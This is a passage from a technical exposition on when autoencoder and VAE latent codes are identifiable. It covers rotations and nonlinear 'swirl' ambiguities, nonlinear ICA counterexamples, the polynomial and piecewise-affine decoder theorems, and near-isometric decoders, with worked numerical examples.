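which is diagonal only if the columns of G are perpendicular. The ELBO equals the log-likelihood of the data minus the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and this posterior. Since rotating the codes leaves the likelihood unchanged, the ELBO is highest for the rotations that make those columns perpendicular.

In the worked example, the best noise variance is 1, the average of the discarded eigenvalues. The best decoder has columns 2.83u₁ and 1.73u₂, and the posterior variances are 1/9 and 1/4. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives its two coordinates a posterior correlation of about 0.38. With the best diagonal S, the ELBO is then 0.08 lower per data point than before the rotation.

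Lucas and colleagues conclude that the linear VAE recovers the scaled principal directions as the columns of its decoder, provided that the eigenvalues are distinct. Reordering the columns or flipping their signs keeps them perpendicular, so they are identifiable only up to signed permutations. If two of the first D eigenvalues are equal, the codes can still rotate within the corresponding plane.

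Engineers usually choose a diagonal S to simplify the computation. With an unrestricted S, the same data would not determine the rotation, so reproducible axes under a diagonal S are not evidence that the data have natural axes.

### Nonnegative codes

Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026), in *Convex Efficient Coding*, obtain axes that do depend on the shape of the data. They assume x = Bz, where B has linearly independent columns. Their network has affine layers and more latent units than data coordinates. It must reconstruct the data perfectly with nonnegative codes while minimizing the average squared code and the squared weights. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for each latent unit to carry at most one true latent variable, up to scaling and a shift, though several units may carry the same variable.

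To see why nonnegativity matters, suppose that B is the identity and that (z₁, z₂) is spread evenly over the square [−1, 1]². The code (z₁ + 1, z₂ + 1) is never negative and has an average squared length of 2.67. If we first rotate by 45 degrees, the coordinates range from −1.41 to 1.41, so each needs a larger offset and the average rises to 4.67. Keeping the variables separate therefore gives a smaller code. But if the data are spread evenly over a diamond with corners at distance 1 along the axes, the average is 2.33 for separate coordinates and only 1.33 for rotated ones, so the optimal code mixes the variables. On a disc, every rotation gives the same average.

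When the columns of B are perpendicular, the condition is that the data be "sufficiently rectangular", meaning that their convex hull, the smallest convex shape around them, contains a certain set that one can compute. Dorrell and colleagues extend this to general B with a condition they call tight scattering, which also depends on the covariance and minimum values of the latent variables and the angles between the columns of B. The angles matter because the weight penalty favours similar codes for variables with similar effects on the data. Since the condition involves z and B, checking it from x alone requires assumptions about both.

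### Principal directions and true latent variables

Except in this last model, these results don't guarantee that the codes correspond to what generated the data. Suppose the true latent variable in the worked example is x₃, with variance 1, while x₁ and x₂ are noise from two faulty sensors. Every optimal encoder with D = 2 keeps the noise and discards x₃ completely. Retraining would give the same plane each time, with the lowest possible reconstruction error. Schwab and colleagues similarly note that a direction can have a large variance and still be irrelevant to the output being predicted.

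If the noise has the same variance in every direction and is uncorrelated with the signal, it adds the same amount to each eigenvalue, and the principal subspace is the one that the latent variables span (assuming D is the true number of them). But the principal directions may still be mixtures. For example, if z₁ and z₂ are independent latent variables with variance 1, and the data are (z₁ + z₂, z₂) plus a little equal noise, the first principal component is approximately 0.85z₁ + 1.38z₂. A linear VAE would find this combination on every run, rather than z₁ or z₂ alone. Separating them requires a further assumption about their distribution, such as the one used in independent component analysis.

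## Why reconstruction alone does not fix a nonlinear encoder

The two halves of a linear autoencoder are matrices, so only a matrix can slip in between them unnoticed. Nonlinear networks leave room for much more. Take any bijection h of the latent space and change the encoder and decoder to

f′ = h∘f and g′ = g∘h⁻¹

Let f be the encoder, g the decoder and h an invertible map, and define f′ = h∘f and g′ = g∘h⁻¹. Then g′(f′(x)) = g(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))) = g(f(x)), so every reconstruction and its error stay the same. If the networks can represent f′ and g′, minimizing the reconstruction loss does not favor f over f′.

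Conversely, suppose two autoencoders with encoders f and f′ give the same reconstructions, and neither decoder maps two codes to the same output. Each reconstruction then comes from exactly one code in each autoencoder. Pairing these codes gives a bijection h with f′ = h∘f, so reconstruction identifies the encoder only up to the bijections that the networks can represent.

Ahuja and colleagues obtain the same class of ambiguities as a special case of their theorem about known laws of motion. If the decoder must produce the next video frame from m(z), where m is the law of motion, the remaining ambiguities are the bijections a that commute with m, meaning a∘m = m∘a. A standard autoencoder reconstructs the same frame, so m is the identity and every bijection commutes with it.

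It doesn't take an exotic network to use this freedom. Let D = 2 and

h(c₁, c₂) = (c₁, c₂ + |c₁|)

A hidden layer of four ReLU units computes this map exactly, and another four compute its inverse, which subtracts |c₁|. Suppose that in the original codes c₁ is the slant of a handwritten digit. The codes (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0) lie on a line, but h sends them to (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), which form a V, so slant no longer has a single direction. Interpolation also gives different results. Halfway between the two outer codes, the old decoder produces the digit g(0, 0). Halfway between the corresponding new codes, the new decoder produces g(0, 1), a different digit, even though both autoencoders rebuild every training image identically.

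A network of fixed size may not have four extra units, and a linear decoder can't compensate for a nonlinear h. But large enough networks can approximate any continuous h on a bounded region as closely as we like. For general deep latent variable models, *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models* (2025) describes the remaining freedom as all diffeomorphisms of the latent space, meaning smooth bijections with smooth inverses.

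### Fixing the distribution of the codes

Also requiring the codes to follow a standard Gaussian distribution, as variational autoencoders encourage them to do, would rule out the map above, because adding |c₁| gives the second coordinate a positive mean and makes it depend on the first. If this requirement also ruled out every other curved h, only rotations and reflections would remain.

Those rotations are invisible to any objective that evaluates codes only through their distribution, as *DSReg* (2026) points out. But the same symmetry hides nonlinear maps as well, because the Gaussian density depends only on the distance from the origin. In two dimensions, rotate each point about the origin by an angle of π/2 times its radius:

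h(c) = R(π‖c‖/2) c

where R(θ) is the anticlockwise rotation by θ. The point (1, 0) has radius 1, so it turns by 90 degrees and lands on (0, 1). The point (2, 0) turns by 180 degrees and lands on (−2, 0). A linear map that sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) would have to send (2, 0) to (0, 2), so this map, which we can call the swirl, isn't linear. It is a bijection, since rotating each point back by the same angle undoes it.

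The swirl leaves the standard Gaussian distribution unchanged. At any given radius, the angle of a standard Gaussian point is uniform around the circle. The swirl keeps the radius and adds the same amount to every angle at that radius, so the angle stays uniform. Both f and h∘f therefore produce standard Gaussian codes with independent coordinates, and a penalty on correlations, a test of independence and a test of normality would all give the same result for both.

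*Beyond Normal* (2023) proves this for any number of dimensions, using a map h that applies to each point c a rotation that depends smoothly on the squared radius. Since c and h(c) have the same norm, the density is the same at both, and it remains to show that h preserves volume. Up to a rotation, the derivative of h at c is I + 2Accᵀ, where A is a skew-symmetric matrix (Aᵀ = −A). Its determinant is 1 + 2cᵀAc, which equals 1 because cᵀAc is zero for every skew-symmetric A.

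For standard Gaussian codes, the best matrix from f(x) to h(f(x)), where h is the swirl, explains only about 32% of the variance of the new codes. This share falls towards zero as the swirl's angle is made to grow faster with the radius. Two encoders can therefore both have Gaussian codes and allow perfect reconstruction, yet have almost no linear relationship to each other.

### What was known from nonlinear ICA

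Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the latent variables are statistically independent. If g* is linear, this assumption determines them up to order, sign and scale, provided that at most one of them is Gaussian. If g* is nonlinear, independence is not enough to determine them, even when none of them is Gaussian.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace the counterexample to Darmois in 1952. Given two variables x₁ and x₂, he defined a third variable as the probability, given x₁, that x₂ falls below its observed value. This variable is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever x₁ is, so it is independent of x₁.

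Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂. We can build a code by replacing x₁ with its cumulative probability and x₂ with its cumulative probability given x₁. For the latent point (0.2, 0.3), x₁ is 0.5, which has cumulative probability 0.125. When x₁ = 0.5, x₂ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, so the value 0.3 becomes 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The code is therefore (0.125, 0.6). Across all the data, the two code coordinates are independent and uniform, just like the true latent variables, but the first is a function of z₁ + z₂. The same construction works for almost any other starting variable in place of the sum.

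*On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) showed that infinitely many solutions always exist if the mixing function (g* in our notation) is unrestricted, and constructed parametrised families of them. In his annotated list *Publications*, Hyvärinen describes the longer 1999 article, *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis: Existence and Uniqueness Results*, as showing that the solution is highly non-unique if the data have no temporal structure. The 1999 article also proposed an identifiable version that strongly restricts the nonlinearity.

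*Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) also attributes radius-dependent rotations to Hyvärinen and Pajunen, in a version for latent variables that are uniform on a cube. This version rotates points around a center inside the cube, by an angle that falls to zero before the faces. The distribution stays uniform, and points near the faces do not move. So even someone who knew the correct codes near the faces could not deduce the codes in the middle.

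Darmois's construction assumes as many observed variables as latent ones, but an autoencoder has far more observed variables (n) than latent ones (D). *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2023) points out that the construction doesn't directly give a false solution in this case. But one can still build a false solution by applying it to a rotated copy of the latent variables and composing the result with g*.

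### The impossibility theorem and the study of 12,000 models

By 2018 many researchers were training variational autoencoders to learn "disentangled" codes, in which a change in one true factor, such as an object's position, changes only one coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such codes from data alone is impossible in general without further assumptions. For any two or more independent latent variables z with a density, infinitely many bijections h leave the distribution of z unchanged but make every coordinate of h(z) depend on every coordinate of z. Since z and h(z) can generate exactly the same data, no method that uses only the data can learn a code that is disentangled with respect to both.

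The construction converts each coordinate separately to a standard Gaussian, multiplies the result by an orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, and converts each coordinate back. With two uniform variables and a rotation by 45 degrees, (0.5, 0.5) maps to itself, (0.7, 0.5) maps to (0.64, 0.64), and (0.9, 0.5) maps to (0.82, 0.82). An affine map that agreed on the first two points would send the third to (0.79, 0.79), so the map is slightly nonlinear.

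If the latent variables are Gaussian to begin with, however, the conversions do nothing and only the orthogonal matrix is left. Linear identifiability allows for an orthogonal matrix anyway. The construction therefore rules out disentanglement under a Gaussian distribution but not linear identifiability, and for that we need the swirl. (Hyvärinen and colleagues regard the theorem as a slight variation on Darmois, and Locatello and colleagues themselves acknowledge similar results in nonlinear ICA.)

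In the same paper, Locatello and colleagues trained six kinds of variational autoencoder on seven sets of images, with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination, for a total of 12,600 models. All had the same convolutional architecture and D = 10. The images came with known factors such as shape, position and colour, so the researchers could use six published disentanglement scores to compare the codes with those factors.

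On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in these scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed. A run with a poor setting and a good seed often beat one with a good setting and a bad seed. Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels, since reconstruction error and other label-free measures showed no consistent relationship with the scores. When settings that did well on one dataset were used on another, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one on the same score only 59% of the time.

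These results count against reading meaning from single coordinates. They are less informative about linear identifiability, because the scores depend on the axes. If two runs learned the same codes up to a 45-degree rotation, one could score well and the other badly. The experiment didn't test whether a linear map would align the codes from different runs.

Later work has narrowed the conclusion more than overturned it. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem doesn't account for the structure of real data, so some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution. Nelson and colleagues report that an ordinary autoencoder followed by linear ICA disentangles several synthetic benchmarks about as well as some of the best specialised methods. Linear ICA can't undo nonlinear distortion, so it should have failed if the codes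 had been badly curved relative to the true factors. At least on these simple images, most of the ambiguity therefore seems to have been linear.

### Do trained networks use this freedom?

The impossibility results cover every solution that could minimise the loss, whereas a training run finds one solution by following a particular optimisation path. Nelson and colleagues describe learned representations as surprisingly stable, and there are reasons to expect trained encoders to agree with each other more closely than the theorems guarantee.

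At radius 2, the swirl stretches small differences between codes by a factor of 3.4 in one direction and shrinks them by the same factor in another. If f and g are smooth, their swirled versions have to bend much more sharply, which will usually take larger weights or more units. Weight decay and small initial weights could plausibly steer training away from them. Variational autoencoders have a more specific bias. Buchholz and colleagues cite several papers which found that training them pushes the columns of the decoder's Jacobian towards being perpendicular. Column i of the Jacobian is the direction in which the reconstruction moves when coordinate i of the code changes. Composing such a decoder with a swirl generally makes the columns no longer perpendicular.

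Reconstruction alone leaves the encoder free to differ by a curved map h, but training may rarely use that freedom. This seems likely for many models, but "networks prefer simple functions" isn't an identifiability claim, because it doesn't specify which maps h the preference excludes. To make it one, we can either prove that a stated restriction on the model rules out the curved maps, or retrain the model and measure how well a matrix relates the codes. A measurement supports a claim about that architecture, dataset and training procedure, and may not carry over to others.

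Requiring the decoder to preserve volume is not enough, because the swirl also preserves volume. Buchholz and colleagues prove that independent latent variables remain unidentifiable under this restriction, even if we know their distribution. They also show that if g* preserves angles, the latent variables are identifiable up to order, sign, shift and a common scale, provided at most one of them is Gaussian. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) uses a weaker condition than angle preservation, that the Jacobian's columns are perpendicular, to distinguish a large class of true solutions from Darmois's false ones.

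Even a strong bias towards simple maps would only make training runs agree with each other, without ensuring that they recover the true latent variables. Locatello and colleagues therefore ask for assumptions about the data as well as the model.

Researchers have restricted the freedom in four main ways. They limit the form of the decoder so that it can't undo a curved h, or limit how much it can distort distances, which excludes maps that stretch as much as the swirl. They also supply side information about the latent variables, such as a class label or time index, or replace reconstruction with a different training task, such as predicting a label.

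## Limiting the form of the decoder

If an encoder applies a nonlinear map h to its codes, the decoder has to undo h. A linear decoder can't do this, so its codes are unique up to multiplication by a matrix, even when the encoder is flexible. Some nonlinear decoders are restricted enough to have the same effect.

Suppose D = 1, each data point is a pair x = (z, z²) with z between 0 and 1, and the decoder can output only polynomials of degree 2 or less. If the code is the positive number c for which z = c + c², perfect reconstruction is impossible. The decoder can output the first coordinate, c + c², but not the second, (c + c²)² = c² + 2c³ + c⁴, which has degree 4. If each data point consisted of z alone, this nonlinear code would allow perfect reconstruction.

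### The polynomial theorem

Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, turned this idea into a theorem. (Ahuja also co-wrote the work on known laws of motion discussed earlier, but this theorem needs no such laws.) Let φ(z) be the list of all monomials in z up to degree p. For D = 2 and p = 2 it is

φ(z) = (1, z₁, z₂, z₁², z₁z₂, z₂²)

Any polynomial map of degree p is a matrix of coefficients times φ. The theorem makes four assumptions:

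- The true map is g*(z) = G* φ(z), and G* has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others.
- The learned decoder has the same form, g(c) = G φ(c), with the same degree p.
- Reconstruction is perfect for every data point.
- The possible values of z contain a small D-dimensional ball, and so do the codes.

Then f(x) = A z + b for some invertible matrix A and vector b. The encoder can be any function, and the latent variables can depend on each other in any way, as long as their possible values still fill the ball.

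The proof compares degrees, as in the example:

1. Write c = f(x). Perfect reconstruction means that G φ(c) = G* φ(z) for every data point.
2. Since G* has full column rank, some matrix B undoes it, so φ(z) = BG φ(c). Every monomial of z up to degree p is therefore a polynomial of degree at most p in c.
3. In particular, each zᵢ is a polynomial in c, of some degree k. Degrees add when we multiply polynomials, so zᵢ to the power p has degree kp. But this power is itself one of the monomials in φ(z), so its degree is at most p. Hence k can't be 2 or more.
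4. So z = M c + a for some matrix M and vector a. If M were singular, all values of z would lie in a plane of fewer than D dimensions and couldn't contain a ball. M is therefore invertible, and c is an affine function of z.

Step 3 also uses the assumption about the codes. Two polynomials that agree on a ball have the same coefficients, but two that agree only at scattered points may not. For instance, if z₁ only takes the values 0 and 1, then z₁ = z₁² for every code, so polynomials of different degrees can agree on all the codes.

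### What full column rank requires

For D = 1, the map g*(z) = z³ is injective, but its coefficient matrix is the single row (0, 0, 0, 1), which has rank 1 instead of 4. The learned decoder can be the identity, g(c) = c, which is a polynomial of degree at most 3, and the code is then z³. Requiring degree exactly 3 wouldn't help, because g(c) = c³ + c also reconstructs the data perfectly, with a code that is not affine in z.

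Some later citations of the theorem state its condition as injectivity, meaning that the polynomial never maps two latent values to the same data point. *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning* (2025) restates the theorem this way, and a summary table by Ahuja and colleagues uses the same shorthand. Full column rank implies injectivity, but injectivity alone is not enough, as z³ shows.

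Full column rank requires at least as many data dimensions as there are monomials, which is (D + p choose p). For D = 10, that is 66 when p = 2, 286 when p = 3 and 184,756 when p = 10. One fewer dimension would be enough, since the proof doesn't use the constant term. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with ten latent variables the theorem can't apply to polynomial decoders of degree above 3.

Sparse polynomials need fewer dimensions, because only the monomials that actually appear in g* need columns. Ahuja and colleagues require these to include every zᵢ on its own and at least one high power of a latent variable, with an exponent of at least (p + 1)/2. As stated, this condition is too weak. Let

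g*(z) = (z₁, z₂, z₁³)

with p = 3, which satisfies it. The code (z₁, z₂ + z₁²) still allows perfect reconstruction, with the cubic decoder g(c) = (c₁, c₂ − c₁², c₁³). The proof does work if every latent variable has its own high power. Adding z₂² as a fourth data coordinate would rule out this code, since its decoder would then need the term c₁⁴. With this correction the saving is still large: if g* contains only ten latent variables and their cubes, 20 data dimensions are enough.

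The result may also fail if the learned decoder's degree is too high. A decoder of degree 2p can undo the map (c₁, c₂ + c₁²) for any g* of degree p. Ahuja and colleagues therefore suggest starting from an upper bound on the degree, also requiring the learned coefficient matrix to have full column rank, and lowering the degree until perfect reconstruction is possible. With real data no degree gives exactly zero error, so the user has to choose how much error to accept.

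They also prove a version for maps that are only close to a polynomial. Under several further conditions, including that the latent values fill a large cube with sides from −R to R, the terms of degree k in the map from z to the codes have coefficients of order 1/Rᵏ⁻¹. These small coefficients don't guarantee that the map is nearly linear across the cube. If R = 10, a quadratic term could have the coefficient 0.1, and at z = 10 it would contribute 10, as much as a linear term with coefficient 1.

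### Simulations with polynomial data

To test the theorem, Ahuja and colleagues generated 200-dimensional data from polynomials with random coefficients. The latent variables were either independent, with uniform or Gaussian mixture distributions, or linked by a random causal graph with few or many edges. The researchers trained autoencoders on 10,000 points, with five random seeds per setting. They tested each setting with two decoders, a polynomial of the correct degree and an ordinary neural network. They then fitted a linear regression between the codes and the true latent variables. An R² of 1 means the relationship is exactly affine.

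| Latent variables | Learned decoder | D = 6, p = 2 | D = 6, p = 3 | D = 10, p = 2 | D = 10, p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Polynomial | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Uniform | Network | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian mixture | Polynomial | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Gaussian mixture | Network | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Sparse causal graph | Polynomial | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
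| Sparse causal graph | Network | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| Dense causal graph | Polynomial | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Dense causal graph | Network | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The polynomial decoder has the higher average in every setting, which is good evidence that the form of the decoder matters. But some of the gaps are uncertain, because the 0.11 for networks on sparse graphs has a standard error of 0.43.

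The theorem does not cover the last column, which has 200 data dimensions rather than the required 286. The R² there is still 0.99 for uniform latent variables, which suggests that the rank condition is stricter than necessary, at least for random coefficients.

The theorem doesn't distinguish between independent and causally linked latent variables, so the 0.72 for dense graphs probably reflects imperfect training or limited data. When the researchers added 10,000 training points in which they had set one latent variable to a fixed value, this figure rose to 0.97, although the theorem promises an affine relationship with or without them. Nor would the reconstruction error have exposed the problem. It was 1.55 for the dense graphs and 8.59 for the uniform latent variables, which had an R² of 0.99. (The two datasets have different scales, so the raw errors aren't comparable.)

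They also trained a convolutional autoencoder on images of two balls, where the true latent variables are the balls' four coordinates. The R² for predicting these coordinates linearly from the code ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, depending on how the positions were distributed. But the code had 25 coordinates, so it could also encode nonlinear functions of the positions. Even with a high R², the codes from two runs could therefore differ by a nonlinear map.

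### ReLU decoders with a Gaussian-mixture prior

ReLU decoders are much more common than polynomial ones. They compute piecewise affine functions, which divide the latent space into regions and apply a different affine map in each. This form alone doesn't rule out curved codes. The map (c₁, c₂ + |c₁|) from the previous section is also piecewise affine, so a ReLU decoder can undo it.

In *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) also assume that the latent distribution, called the prior, is a mixture of Gaussians with any number of components, known or unknown. The model is x = g*(z) plus noise with a known distribution. If the decoder g* is piecewise affine, continuous and injective, the data distribution determines both the prior and g* up to an affine map of the latent space. Without noise, the encoder inverts the decoder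 on the data, so the encoders f and f′ of any two solutions satisfy f′(x) = A f(x) + b. The theorem needs no class labels or other side information.

Each assumption rules out a map that the other allows. Adding |c₁| to the second coordinate puts a crease in the probability density along the line c₁ = 0, which a Gaussian mixture can't have. The swirl from the previous section leaves a Gaussian distribution unchanged, but it rotates by an angle that varies continuously with the radius, so a piecewise affine decoder can't undo it exactly.

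The proof for the prior uses one small neighbourhood. Suppose two models give the same data distribution. We can choose a data point near which both decoders are affine and invertible. In that neighbourhood, each model's density equals the density of its Gaussian mixture prior after an affine map. Gaussian mixture densities are analytic, so their values in any small ball determine them everywhere. The two transformed mixtures must therefore agree everywhere, so an affine map turns one prior into the other.

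We still have to show that the decoders match too. After we align the priors, any remaining map between the two latent spaces is continuous, piecewise affine and leaves the mixture unchanged. Suppose this map had a fold, with a different affine map on each side. By the same analytic argument, each affine map, extended to the whole space, preserves the mixture and therefore its mean and covariance. The two affine maps also agree along the fold, so they can differ only by a reflection across it. But then the piecewise map would send points on opposite sides of the fold to the same point and wouldn't be injective, so there is no fold.

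A one-dimensional example shows why some injectivity is needed even to identify the prior. Let the decoder be |z|, and compare two mixtures whose components all have equal weight and the same variance, one with centres −2, −1 and 3 and the other with centres −2, 1 and 3. The decoder maps both to the same distribution, but no affine map turns one set of centres into the other, because the gaps between neighbouring centres are 1 and 4 in the first and 3 and 2 in the second. Kivva and colleagues show that a weaker condition than full injectivity, roughly that some region of the data has a unique latent value, is enough to determine the prior. They also show that this condition does not determine the decoder, by giving two different zigzag functions that produce the same data from the same mixture.

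Leaky ReLU networks, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, are injective for almost all weights if no layer is narrower than the one before. The decoder in the two-ball experiment doesn't meet this condition, because it widens from 25 units to 32,768 but then narrows to 12,288 pixel values. It is probably still injective, because the codes form only a 25-dimensional set.

The prior of an ordinary variational autoencoder is a single Gaussian, which counts as a one-component mixture. If the decoder is an injective, continuous ReLU network, the theorem therefore guarantees that the latent space is identifiable up to a rotation or reflection. This guarantee is fragile because a large enough ReLU network can undo the swirl as closely as we like, though never exactly. The resulting model has badly curved codes but almost the same data distribution, so for any given sample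 size, a large enough network makes the difference undetectable. Kivva and colleagues leave the finite-sample question open and point out that their results concern the exact likelihood, whereas variational autoencoders maximise a lower bound on it.

### How closely mixture-prior models agree

Kivva and colleagues first simulated 50 tiny models, with two or three mixture components and two ReLU units, for which they could compute the likelihood numerically. They report that the true parameters were the unique best fit every time, even when the decoder wasn't injective or the model allowed for too many components. (Presumably they discounted trivial ties, such as swapping the two units.)

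They next trained a variational autoencoder with a mixture prior five times on a pinwheel-shaped dataset with three clusters. To compare two runs, they matched up the code coordinates and averaged the correlations, before and after aligning the codes with an affine map. By the paper's definitions, the average was 1.0 before alignment and 0.87 after. The labels look swapped, since alignment should raise the correlation, as it did in their next experiment.

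On MNIST they trained a related model ten times. The average correlation between runs was about 0.7 before aligning the codes with an affine map, and 0.91 (with ReLU units) or 0.94 (with leaky ReLU units) afterwards. They fitted each map on half of the data and tested it on the other half, so overfitting can't explain the improvement. A correlation of 0.91 is good but well short of the theorem's exact match, since it leaves about 17% of the variance unexplained. The experiment also doesn't show how much of the agreement is due to the mixture prior, because training may favour similar codes without it.

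### Do images and text have this form?

Both theorems restrict the true map g* as well as the learned decoder, and the restriction on g* is harder to defend. The sliding white square from the first section violates the polynomial assumption. Each pixel is black, with value zero, while the square is somewhere else, and a polynomial that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. So no polynomial of any degree can produce these images exactly.

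The piecewise affine assumption fits this example better. If the drawing program shades each pixel by the fraction that the square covers, the brightness changes linearly as an edge crosses the pixel, so g* is piecewise affine. But if the square can also move up and down, the shading of a pixel at the square's corner is the product of a horizontal and a vertical fraction, which is not piecewise affine. The prior is also a problem because a Gaussian mixture gives every position a positive density, including positions outside the frame.

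Learned image decoders are piecewise affine if they use only convolutions, ReLU-type units and fixed rescaling. They are no longer piecewise affine if they include a sigmoid at the output, a smooth activation function or an attention layer. Kivva and colleagues acknowledge that an architecture can be common without being a realistic model of the data, and that the piecewise affine assumption may not hold for real problems.

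Text fits these assumptions less well. Its tokens are discrete, and a text decoder usually outputs probabilities through a softmax, which is neither polynomial nor piecewise affine. Many plausible latent variables, such as the language or tense of a sentence, take only a few values, so they don't fill a ball.

The polynomial proof is more useful than these objections suggest if the only question is whether retraining gives the same codes. Suppose two polynomial decoders of degree p, with coefficient matrices G and G′, give identical reconstructions of every data point. Then G φ(c) = G′ φ(c′), and if G′ has full column rank and the codes c contain a ball, the same argument shows that c′ is an affine function of c. This argument does not involve the true map g*, and one can check the rank of G′ on the trained model. Its weakness is that it requires identical reconstructions, whereas two imperfect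 autoencoders can have the same average error but reconstruct individual data points differently.

### Recent extensions

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 build on the polynomial theorem, mostly by adding to its conclusion rather than relaxing its assumptions. *Causal Representation Learning from Network Data* (2025) includes a version in which the data distribution also determines the number of latent variables, so D need not be known in advance. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025) describes the full-rank polynomial decoder as a pivotal assumption behind the discrepancy-VAE, a variational autoencoder for data from perturbed cells. Biologists who rely on the model's identifiability guarantee therefore assume that gene measurements are polynomial functions of a few latent variables.

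*Addressing Instrument-Outcome Confounding in Mendelian Randomization through Representation Learning* (2026) splits the latent variables into two independent blocks and requires one block of the codes to be invariant across several datasets. With polynomial maps, these codes recover the invariant latent variables up to an affine map. If the researcher makes the block too small, the codes recover only a linear projection of those variables. Adding an independence constraint also separates the other block, up to an affine map. Ahuja and colleagues treated the affine result as a first step and used interventions to go beyond it.

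*Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning* (2026) moves the polynomial assumption from the decoder to the latent variables' equations of motion. The map from latent variables to data then only has to be smooth and invertible. For video, polynomial equations of motion are often easier to justify than a polynomial decoder. The theorem also assumes that each learned variable is a polynomial function of one true variable, and shows that this function is affine in some cases but not all.

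## Limiting how much the decoder distorts distances

The theorems about polynomial and ReLU decoders restrict the decoder's formula. We can instead limit how much the decoder stretches or shrinks distances. A tight enough limit excludes the swirl, because if the original decoder preserves distances, the decoder that undoes the swirl can't preserve them.

### Isometry and the constant 1+L

An isometry is a map that preserves distances. For a decoder the useful version is local: a small step in the latent space should move the output by the same length. Rolling up a sheet of paper is an example. The decoder

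g(c₁, c₂) = (cos c₁, sin c₁, c₂)

wraps a flat strip around a cylinder without stretching it. The codes (0, 0) and (π, 0) are 3.14 apart, and so are their outputs if we measure along the paper, but the straight line through the cylinder is only 2 long.

If the decoder is a local isometry, its Jacobian J satisfies JᵀJ = I at every code. Equivalently, all the singular values of J are 1. The singular values are the factors by which the decoder stretches small steps in D perpendicular directions.

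To allow some distortion, Nelson and colleagues call a decoder locally (1+L)-bi-Lipschitz if every code c has a neighbourhood in which all codes c′ satisfy

‖c − c′‖ / (1+L) ≤ ‖g(c) − g(c′)‖ ≤ (1+L) ‖c − c′‖

For a smooth decoder, this condition keeps every singular value of J between 1/(1+L) and 1+L. With L = 0.1, the decoder can stretch a small step by at most 10% and shrink it by at most about 9%. The condition also fixes the approximate scale of the codes, which reconstruction alone does not. If the decoder is an isometry and we double all the codes, the new decoder must halve every step to produce the same outputs, so L must be at least 1.

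### If distances are preserved exactly

Suppose two autoencoders give the same output for every data point, and both decoders are injective local isometries. Let T be the map that takes each code of the first to the matching code of the second, so that f′(x) = T(f(x)). Since the outputs agree, g′(T(c)) = g(c), or T = g′⁻¹∘g. If the codes fill a convex region in each latent space, meaning that the region contains the straight segment between any two of its points, T must be rigid:

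1. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of g is the Jacobian of g′ times the Jacobian of T. The two decoders' Jacobians preserve the length of every small step, so the Jacobian of T does too, and T is a local isometry.
2. Take two codes a and b. T turns the segment between them into a curve of the same length, so T(a) and T(b) are at most ‖a − b‖ apart. The same argument for T⁻¹ shows that they can't be closer than that. T therefore preserves all distances, not just small ones.
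3. The midpoint of a and b is the only point that lies half of ‖a − b‖ from both. T preserves these distances, so it sends midpoints to midpoints. Repeated halving and continuity extend this to every point of the segment, which makes T affine.

An affine map that preserves distances is a rotation or reflection followed by a shift, so f′(x) = Q f(x) + b. Step 3 is the easy case of the Mazur–Ulam theorem, by which every isometry from one normed space onto another is affine.

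Convexity shortens the proof, but for exact isometries a connected region is enough. Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024), in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*, trace this result to Liouville in the 19th century. The result can fail if D is larger than the number of directions in which the data vary, because the codes then form a thin sheet inside the latent space. One encoder could leave the sheet flat and another could roll it up without stretching it, and no matrix would relate their codes.

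Unlike the earlier theorems, this one assumes nothing about the true map g* or the distribution of the latent variables.

### The theorem for nearly isometric decoders

Trained decoders distort distances at least a little. Theorem 1 of Nelson and colleagues covers this case and gives ε-near-identifiability up to rigid maps, with

ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

Here Δ is the latent diameter and c_D is a constant that depends only on D. The theorem assumes the following:

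- Any two minimisers of the expected loss give the same outputs, so that g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)) for almost every x.
- The decoder of every minimiser is injective, has a continuous derivative and is locally (1+L)-bi-Lipschitz, with the same L for all of them.
- The codes of every minimiser fill a convex and bounded region.

The proof follows the exact case. T composes one decoder with the inverse of another, so its constant is at most (1+L)² = 1 + 2L + L². Convexity extends this local bound to codes that are far apart. No two codes are more than Δ apart, so T changes any distance by at most (2L + L²)Δ. Väisälä, in *Isometric approximation property of unbounded sets*, calls a map with such an additive bound a nearisometry. A 2001 theorem by Alestalo, Trotsenko and Väisälä then gives an isometry that stays within ε of T everywhere.

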